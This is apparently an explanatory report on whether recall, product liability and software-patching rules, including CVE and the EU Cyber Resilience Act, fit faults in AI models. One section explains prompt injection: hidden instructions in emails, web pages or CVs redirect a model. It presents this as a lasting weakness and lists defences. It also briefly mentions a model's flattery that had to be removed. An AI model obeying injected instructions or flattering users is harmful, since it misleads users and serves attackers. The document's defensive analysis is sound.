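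The comparison with aviation is a good reply to anyone who demands a guarantee of zero failures, but it has limits. Aircraft failure rates are too low to demonstrate by flying prototypes, so engineers calculate them partly from the reliability of separate parts and backups. An AI developer might try the same calculation for a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times and a filter that misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, one answer in a million is dangerous and gets through, but the rate could be as high as one in 1,000 if the same odd wording defeats both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a proof that, when nothing is known about how failures coincide, testing the parts of such a system separately gives no advantage over testing the whole.

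In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of "zero events" how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. AI developers often don't answer the equivalent questions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0 percent without a denominator may not even mean zero failures, because the developer may have rounded it.

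For the chatbot in the example, a meaningful claim might be that, with 95 percent confidence, this version recommends more than the maximum dose in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to questions drawn at random from last month's conversations about medicines. The developer could support this claim by testing 30,000 independent answers and finding no failures. A test plan that allowed one failure would need about 47,000 answers. The claim would apply only to that version and to ordinary users. Resistance to attackers needs a separate standard, such as the hours of skilled effort needed to find a serious weakness.

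Changing only the definition of a failure can change the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates failure rates under three definitions, the narrowest counting only harmful answers and the broadest also counting missing refusals and gibberish. The result also depends on whether prompts or answers are counted. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of 328 test prompts, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt. As Kaur notes, readers can't calculate from this what share of the answers was harmful, which matters because users receive individual answers.

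The right limit on failures depends on the harm and the number of users. If a service gives 100 million relevant answers a day, one failure in 10,000 means 10,000 failures a day. That would be acceptable if the model were making stray mentions of goblins, but not if it were recommending lethal doses. Kaur shows how a regulator could turn such a judgement into a test size. Suppose the regulator considers releasing a faulty model 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be faulty or sound. A test with no failures must then cut the odds of a fault by a factor of 100. This takes 915 questions if a faulty model fails once in 100 answers and a sound one fails half as often. It takes about 92,000 if the faulty model fails once in 10,000 answers and the sound one still fails half as often.

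For the rarest and worst failures, the required test becomes impractically large, so no developer could show by testing alone that it had met a legal limit on such failures. Developers would have to add other evidence, such as restrictions on what the model's tools can do, and keep checking after release. Real conversations with a hosted model soon outnumber those in any test, and they include wording that nobody thought to try.

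## What does product recall law assume, and does it hold for AI?

Lawmakers who want AI companies to recall faulty models are borrowing a procedure developed for physical goods such as kettles, cots and cars. Recalls depend less on repair than many people suppose, because a company that can't fix a product can usually take it back and refund the buyer.

### The steps of a recall

Suppose a company learns that the handles of some of its kettles come loose and spill boiling water. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about any defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission's rules give it 24 hours to report, though a company that is unsure whether it must report can first investigate for up to ten working days. Whether the hazard is substantial depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of kettles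 sold and how badly they could hurt someone. The company and the commission then usually agree on a plan. The company stops selling the kettles, publishes a notice, offers owners a repair, a replacement or a refund, and regularly reports how many kettles it has dealt with. If it refuses, the commission can hold a hearing and order it to act.

Vehicles come under a separate law and a separate regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A carmaker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA, and must normally write to the owners within 60 days. It can choose to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price minus depreciation. If the carmaker chooses repair but does not fix the vehicle properly in a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the owner. Every quarter it reports how many vehicles it has remedied.

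In the European Union, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to consumer products that have no more specific safety rules. A manufacturer with reason to believe its product is dangerous must act immediately, alert the authorities and contact every affected customer it can identify. The recall notice must show the product, give details such as its batch or serial number, describe the danger and tell people to stop using it. The regulation forbids words like "voluntary" and "precautionary" because they could make the danger seem smaller. Owners can normally choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund.

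All this works for the kettles because the company can tell which ones are affected, describe the defect in a sentence, offer a new handle or a refund, and contact the buyers. Contacting them is often the hardest part. According to figures the Consumer Product Safety Commission presented in 2017, recalls corrected only about 6 percent of affected products already in consumers' hands.

### Tesla's recall by remote update

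The closest precedent for recalling an AI model is the recall of cars that receive software over the internet, which lets a company reach nearly every owner. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering, and the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of all its models with Autopilot, about 2.03 million vehicles, saying the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

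Tesla sent out a software update, so no car had to go back to a garage. According to the recall text that Teslarati quotes, the update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on whether drivers were paying attention, and suspended drivers from automatic steering if they repeatedly failed those checks. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add the warnings.

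By the end of March 2024, Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 vehicles, or 90 percent of those recalled. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 remedied vehicles by the end of 2025, or 98.8 percent, and no unreachable owners. This would be a very high completion rate for a consumer product.

However, the number of vehicles Tesla has dealt with doesn't show whether their drivers now watch the road. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It listed 20 crashes involving vehicles that already had the update. It also noted that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had since released other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

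Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little unless we know how far the cars drove and how often they crashed before. NHTSA's own tests are better evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when the agency covered the driver-facing camera, it could find no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. The agency appears not to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

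In another Tesla case, NHTSA was satisfied once a fault had become much rarer. In 2022 it began investigating 695,000 cars that braked unexpectedly, and Tesla released a software update early that year. TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives the number of reports as 300 when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, though reports had not reached zero, citing what Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) describes as a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. Complaint counts are a rough measure, since owners may tire of reporting.

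### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis with software partly trained on data. It owns the cars and can update every one of them, so it doesn't send recall letters to owners. Even so, it has had trouble making its remedies last.

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The new predictions could wrongly trigger an existing feature that kept its cars from blocking buses, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus still had its stop sign out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), engineers identified this behaviour in October, after an increase in such incidents, and put corrected software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. On 2 December, when every affected vehicle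 already had the corrected software, it decided to conduct a recall.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software correction for cars passing school buses had failed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The correction had looked like an ordinary software repair, with a fault that appeared in one release, a cause that engineers could explain and a fix on every car. The diagnosis may have been right but incomplete, since a car can pass a school bus for more than one reason.

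The same thing happened on freeways. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided in June to recall the vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and make the cars slow down near them. All 3,871 vehicles had it by 29 June.

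Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but three days later another three cars drove into lanes closed off by cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*; Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and as of late November it was still working on a final remedy.

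| Waymo recall | Vehicles | First measure | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | New software on every car | More violations; inquiry opened in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on weather and routes | Final remedy still in development at the time of filing |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway limits, then new software on every car | Eleven entries into closed lanes in October and November |
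| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Final remedy still in development in late November |

Recall law evidently accepts a temporary mitigation while engineers work on a better fix. NHTSA (2026) recorded an "interim remedy" for the flooded roads that restricted where and in what weather the cars could drive. A chatbot provider could similarly switch off medical advice while it works on dangerous answers about doses. The driving restrictions also worked more predictably than the retrained or rewritten software, because a car kept off freeways can't drive into a closed freeway lane.

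A product can also be safer than the alternative and still need a recall. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is correct, the cars shouldn't drive through roadworks. Likewise, an AI company couldn't avoid a recall just by showing that its model gives better medical advice than most websites. But a regulator deciding whether to shut the model down would have to consider what people would use instead.

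NHTSA's recall form also has a space for how the new component differs from the old one, but none for test results or for how often the fault still occurs. This weakness would matter for AI, because a company can complete every step of a recall on every unit without showing that the behaviour has changed. The safeguard is that NHTSA can reopen the matter, as it did for both Tesla and Waymo, but this depends on people noticing and reporting crashes or violations.

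### Approving changes to medical software in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, which a company may want to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, US law has therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

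According to the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans might allow yearly retraining on images from new kinds of scanner. The company could release a new version without asking the agency again if it found at least 95 percent of the strokes in a reserved set of scans and raised no more false alarms than the old version. Otherwise, the company would have to keep the old version. Teaching the program to find tumours would be outside the plan and need a new application.

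These plans suit trained models better than recall law does, because they don't require anyone to explain what changed in the weights. The manufacturer commits in advance to a measurement and a limit, as Kaur recommends for tests of chatbots. But the scan reader has one task, and doctors can later establish whether a patient had a stroke, whereas a general chatbot has many tasks and no comparable list of right answers.

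A plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw. OpenAI did not expect to need to remove flattery from GPT-4o in April 2025, so a plan written that January would probably not have mentioned it. A regulator could still approve some emergency measures in advance, such as returning to the previous version or sending certain questions to a stricter filter, because these don't depend on knowing what the fault will be.

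### Duties to warn and recall in US courts

Courts deal with dangerous products when injured people sue. In the United States this is mostly state law, and many courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of legal principles by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. It says that a seller has to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would. That is the case when:

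- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk;
- the seller can get a warning to them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

The duty to recall is much narrower. Under the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has specifically ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. One reason is cost, since a carmaker that had to recall its old cars whenever it designed a safer one might stop designing safer ones.

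This reasoning is less persuasive for hosted models, which a provider can replace without collecting anything. It applies more strongly to open-weight models, because better ones appear every few months and the developer can't collect the old ones. The duty to warn is also easier to meet for hosted models. The provider can show a message to every user, while the developer of an open-weight model may only be able to post one on the download page.

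A court first has to accept that the model is a product. Product liability law developed around tangible goods, and courts are unsure whether it covers AI models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The parties later settled.

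Some legislators want to remove the doubt. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary says the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring claims under federal law when one causes harm. The Vermont Legislature's bill *H.792* (2026) would define a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that result from the intended development process. Such a definition would cover unintended behaviors like OpenAI's goblins, and an injured person would not need to find a bad decision by an engineer.

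### Missing updates under the new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the European market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property and for the loss of personal data. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

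A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. For software, this defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control under the directive. The directive does not itself require anyone to supply them, but a company that leaves a dangerous fault in place may have to pay for the resulting harm.

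A hosted model is under its provider's control. The legal position of an open-weight model is harder to predict, because its developer can publish a safer version but can't install it on other people's computers. The directive's introductory text says that a manufacturer should not be liable when an owner fails to install an update it supplied. A court could therefore find that the developer of an open-weight model must offer a corrected version but isn't responsible for people who keep the old one. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That might protect a university but not a company that gives away a model to attract customers.

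Manufacturers have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It does not cover a known fault that nobody can fully correct, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent facts. Liability for such a fault depends mainly on how much safety the public is entitled to expect. A company that advertises a chatbot as a source of medical advice will find it harder to argue that people should have expected mistakes.

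### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful AI, published a draft bill for American states to adopt. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would treat harmful outputs as produced by the model even if nobody foresaw them, and developers couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

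To decide whether a model is defective, a court would apply the state's existing law and consider further factors, including whether people could realistically have intervened in time, how thoroughly the developer tested the model before release, and whether it tested again after fine-tuning. The court would also consider how the developer monitored the model in use and whether it had processes for "timely investigation, mitigation, model update, or withdrawal". A model could also be defective if the developer failed to warn about a risk it knew or should have known of. Developers would have to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

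Tsalidis includes no duty to recall a model or eliminate a fault. A developer would have to show sensible procedures, which is mostly a duty to take stated steps. But even a developer that followed the best current practice might have to pay for harm it could not have prevented. Supporters can reply that somebody bears the cost in any case, and that the developer is better placed to reduce it than the injured person. Compensation is also possible when no repair exists, and in that respect liability requires less of engineers than an order to fix the model would.

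The bill is hardest on developers who release weights. A developer is not the manufacturer if it can prove that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change that the developer should have known the release would make possible. A warning about such changes, like the one in OpenAI's model card, would show that the developer had foreseen them and could leave it liable for what the altered copies do.

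### The four assumptions applied to AI models

| Assumption | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The affected units can be identified | Yes, if the provider records every change | Exact copies can; altered copies often can't |
| The defect can be described | Usually as a rate under stated conditions | The same, but altered copies may behave differently |
| A remedy exists | The provider can switch the model off, and may be able to repair or replace it | The developer can publish a better version, but the old one still works |
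| The maker can reach the owners | Yes, through the service | Only those who look for news or left their details |

A name and version number are enough to identify a kettle, but not a hosted chatbot, because its provider may change the system prompt or filters several times without changing the model's name. A useful recall notice would therefore have to specify the dates and components involved, and the provider would need more complete records than xAI's published history of Grok's prompts.

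With open weights, anyone can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file and check whether it matches the recalled one. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people routinely fine-tune models, compress them to run on smaller computers or merge them with others. Some of these modified versions will still have the fault. Finding out which ones means testing each separately, as it would for kettles whose owners had rebuilt them in thousands of different ways.

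The defect is hard to describe for both kinds of model. Waymo could at least name the situation in which its cars went wrong. A chatbot's fault may depend on wording that nobody has fully identified, so the notice might contain only a warning that the model sometimes recommends dangerous doses, more often in some languages than in others. This is enough to alert people but doesn't help a repairer much.

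The remedies in product recall law don't fit AI well. Millions of people use chatbots without paying, so there is nothing to refund. A replacement model may have the same fault. The closest equivalent to taking back a faulty product is switching the model off, which the provider can do only if it hosts the model.

Fixes reach the users of a hosted model so easily that people can overlook the faulty answers already in use. A kettle with a new handle is safe from then on, but after a chatbot is corrected, someone may still have last week's dangerous dose written down, and a company may still be running code that the faulty version wrote. A provider that keeps conversations could search them and warn the people affected, much as a carmaker writes to owners, although many users would object to the search. The developer of an open-weight model could not do this because it has no conversations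 to search.

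## What do software patching rules assume, and do they hold for AI?

Over about 30 years, programmers and security researchers have developed a routine for reporting dangerous software faults, correcting them and telling users. Governments now set legal deadlines for several of these steps. The routine works for the code around a model but fits the model's learned behaviour less well, because most of the steps assume that somebody will eventually produce a patch.

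### From private report to installed patch

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could exploit. Researchers who find one usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maker first and the public later. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines this as waiting until the maker has had "sufficient time to address the vulnerability". Many researchers allow 90 days and then publish even if there is no patch, since a maker without a deadline might leave the fault in place.

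A vulnerability also needs a name. The token leak in curl is CVE-2026-3783, an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry describes one fault and names the affected product and versions. Approved organisations, many of them software makers, assign the numbers. A bank can then scan its computers for the faulty versions of curl and be sure it is looking for the fault the curl project corrected.

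Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a fault whose effects stay within the vulnerable component has the score

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

ease of attack = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action

score = impact + ease of attack, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. Suppose anyone on the internet can read all of a server's secrets but can't alter or delete anything. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The attack is as easy as the scoring system allows, which gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The score is 7.5, or "high". If the attack works only under conditions the attacker can't control, the complexity value falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score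 falls to 5.9.

The last step, installation, is often the slowest. Attackers can study a published patch to find out what it corrects, so users who delay installing it may be in more danger than before its release. According to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully dealt with only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those known to be exploited in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to do so rose to 43 days. The number of known vulnerabilities is also growing quickly, partly because AI helps people find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast of 70,135 new CVE entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025.

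### Patch deadlines for US agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian government networks, keeps that list of exploited vulnerabilities. Until June 2026, it gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with most new entries, however serious. It then replaced this rule with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks (CISA, 2026).

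Agencies must now ask four questions. Can outsiders reach the system over the internet? Is the vulnerability on CISA's list? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would it give the attacker total or only partial control? Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a security company's guide, sorts the 16 possible combinations of answers into five deadlines:

| Deadline | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | The vulnerability is on the list and gives total control |
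| 3 days | Certain other high-risk cases, such as an exposed system that an automated attack could take over completely |
| 14 days | Most other listed vulnerabilities and several high-risk unlisted ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk cases, such as an internal system where an automated attack would give partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors is present |

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. An agency that takes a system off the internet can get more time. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and about 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. Even so, Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days.

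AI faults would often fall outside this scheme. CISA's list identifies vulnerabilities by CVE number, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes, so a fault without a number can't be on it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), adds that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or mitigation already exists, and that the guidance doesn't address vulnerabilities without a patch.

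The rules are more flexible for companies that sell cloud services to the government. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves these services, lets companies reduce a vulnerability until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system over the internet, instead of removing it completely. A rule like this would suit AI better, because a developer could comply by making an attack much harder.

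### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The US directive applies to the organisations that install patches, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies mainly to the manufacturers that supply them. The Act covers connected devices and software sold in the EU.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. For an incident, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the deadline as one month after the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers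 file each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, and it also goes to the relevant national response teams. The duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, though manufacturers don't have to search their old products for faults.

Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). The act's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years. A manufacturer that learns its product doesn't meet the act's security requirements must correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it where appropriate.

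Lawmakers have already adjusted related rules. An amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, added a provision on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the provision as applicable since 2 August 2026. In June, the Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity. Six governments, including those of France and Germany, had supported a paper against the package's plan for a single entry point for incident reports, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026).

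The act could cover a chatbot that a company supplies as an app, including the remote computing the app needs, but it generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. It deals only with security. An incident is severe if it threatens the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of important data or functions, or if it lets malicious code run. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose to someone who asked an honest question, nobody has attacked anything, and the company would probably have nothing to report.

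Some of the wording allows for faults that have no complete fix. In the official text, the 14-day period for sending the final report starts when "a corrective or mitigating measure is available". If it started only with a corrective measure, a developer that could make a fault rarer but not remove it might never have to send the report.

Another provision would suit AI less well. It lets a manufacturer correct only the newest version of its software if users of older versions can switch to it for free, without paying to adapt their systems. This is reasonable for curl, because the new version does the same job as the old one. But a company that has spent months testing its prompts on one model may have to repeat that work on the next.

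### Which AI faults fit the system

This routine assumes that people can name a fault, reproduce it, say which versions have it and remove it. Ordinary code in an AI product meets these conditions about as well as curl does. The chipmaker NVIDIA therefore argues that CVE numbers should generally go to flaws in applications and software frameworks, such as insecure handling of user sessions, and not to models. For tampered weights or poisoned training data, NVIDIA prefers the methods companies use to check their suppliers. It regards a model's tendency to memorise data or show bias as a statistical property that application designers have to allow for.

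This division keeps the list useful to people who need something to install, but it leaves many of the faults that users complain about without a public name. It also doesn't settle whether those faults could have one. The CVE rules generally give two vulnerabilities separate numbers if the maker can fix them independently. A model might give dangerous instructions when users ask in the past tense, in translation or as part of a role play. Further training might reduce all three problems or only one, so nobody can know in advance whether to count one fault or three.

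Reproducing a fault is also harder when the same prompt works on one attempt and fails on the next. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone scoring its severity could call it difficult because success depends on chance, or easy because an attacker can automate thousands of attempts. In the earlier example, rating the attack difficult instead of easy lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.9.

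As with recalls, a model's name isn't enough to identify the affected version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI faults, gives the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told the researchers they need these details and the user's location, but most reporting forms record only the model's name.

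Longpre and colleagues also describe universal flaws, which affect many companies' models. Ordinary software has a partial equivalent, since a fault in curl affects every product that includes it. But the curl project can write one patch for all those products, whereas developers whose models have learned the same bad behaviour must each find and test their own fix. In a recent example of such overlap, Anthropic found that competitors' models could reproduce the behaviour Amazon had reported in Fable 5.

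The CVE programme hasn't settled how far to adapt to AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* show that a working group was drafting a position on CVE numbers for AI-related vulnerabilities before the programme's 2025 conference. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026) record that participants found gaps in how the programme assigns numbers and matches them to products, but reached no clear consensus on wider changes. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI, faults in the AI supply chain and faults unrelated to AI, because it was unclear whether the list could describe AI vulnerabilities adequately. A related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of fault instead of individual cases, and Cisco describes a working group that reviews AI-related additions to it. Such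 a catalogue may suit learned behaviour better, since an entry for a type of weakness doesn't have to name a faulty version or imply that a patch will follow.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Prompt injection is a type of AI vulnerability that looks very much like a problem programmers know how to fix. An attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV to influence the AI system that assesses it.

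Many security specialists compare this with SQL injection. Programs use SQL, a computer language, to read and change databases. If a program inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, a malicious visitor can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text purely as data.

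In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so software can enforce the separation. A language model predicts the next token from a single sequence, and nothing in that process separates instructions from material to read. Developers can label outside material, train the model to prioritize their instructions or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they add a distinction that the model itself doesn't enforce. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

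David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the attacker and can be tricked into using it on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can normally correct such a program, but he thinks developers should assume a language model will remain confusable and should limit the damage it can do. When a model reads an email from a stranger, for example, the product should reduce the model's permissions to those the stranger would have. Companies should also keep records of what the model reads and does, so they can notice failed attacks before one succeeds. If the remaining risk is too high, they may need to do the job without a language model.

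The argument is strong for current models because it depends on how they process text, not on the success rate of any one defence. However, David C words the prediction cautiously, and a future design could keep instructions and data apart. A company can also remove a specific danger from a product even if its model can still be confused. If an email assistant has no way to send messages, hidden instructions can't make it send one. Similarly, OpenAI used ordinary code to restrict ChatGPT to stored web pages while the model had access to private material.

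A prompt injection vulnerability in a product can go through the usual patching process. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned a CVE number to one in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that could disclose information, and fixed the service on its own servers. The CVE number was for a leak in one product, which Microsoft could close without making language models immune to prompt injection.

David C uses the history of SQL injection to warn against waiting for a better remedy. Researchers described the problem in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Safer methods, such as the parameterised query, became the norm only after about a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears that companies will repeat this with AI, and this time there may be no equivalent fix.

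### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Several researchers want to keep the reporting part of this system and widen what people can report. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposed a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. It also defined a model's "intent" as the purposes and uses its developer has stated, so whoever receives a report can compare the model's behaviour with them. If a developer presents a chatbot as a source of medical advice, people could then report it as flawed for recommending dangerous doses, even if nobody had attacked it.

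In 2025, Longpre and other researchers made three main proposals: standard reports and rules of conduct for people who look for flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection for those who follow the rules, and shared arrangements for sending reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends similar measures and describes how sharing could work. A coordination centre would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. For example, Meta could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency could follow reports relevant to cybersecurity.

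In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems accepted different kinds of flaw and classified them differently. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many researchers didn't know where to report a flaw, and someone who found one in several companies' models had to contact each company separately.

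The FLARE-AI reporting system has six required fields and asks further questions only when earlier answers call for them. It produces a standard report that the user can send to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases, or download and send privately. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it. Experts disagreed about how long such a form should be, because people who report flaws want to finish quickly and people who investigate them want details. FLARE-AI's approach is a reasonable compromise, but an ordinary user may still not know which version of the model they used.

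Researchers also need protection because checking a flaw may break a company's terms of use or even the law. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on reporting sexual images of children, which can be illegal to possess for any reason. Permission from a developer can protect researchers from that developer's complaints but not from criminal law, so a safe system has to include guidance on what not to download or send.

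### Deadlines for a response

Receiving reports, sharing them and protecting the people who make them don't depend on having a patch, so AI developers can adopt these practices largely as they are. Deadlines need more adjustment. A developer can realistically confirm within 24 hours that it has received a report, and say within 72 hours which products seem affected and what users can do in the meantime. But it can't promise to eliminate a bad behaviour by a certain date, so a regulator could instead set a date for a further report on what the developer has tried and how often the fault still occurs.

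Publication is harder to schedule for AI because coordinated disclosure usually lets people publish the details once a patch is out, and a flaw in learned behaviour may never have one. If researchers publish early, attackers can use the details against every affected model, but if they wait indefinitely, hospitals and other customers can't judge the risk of the products they are using. The Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial answer. When nobody can yet correct or mitigate a vulnerability, authorities share the details only with those who need to know. For AI, that group would have to include competing developers whose models might have the same flaw. Customers could receive a general warning about which uses to avoid, without enough detail to help an attacker.

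## Which rules and proposals tell developers to correct, withdraw or shut down models?

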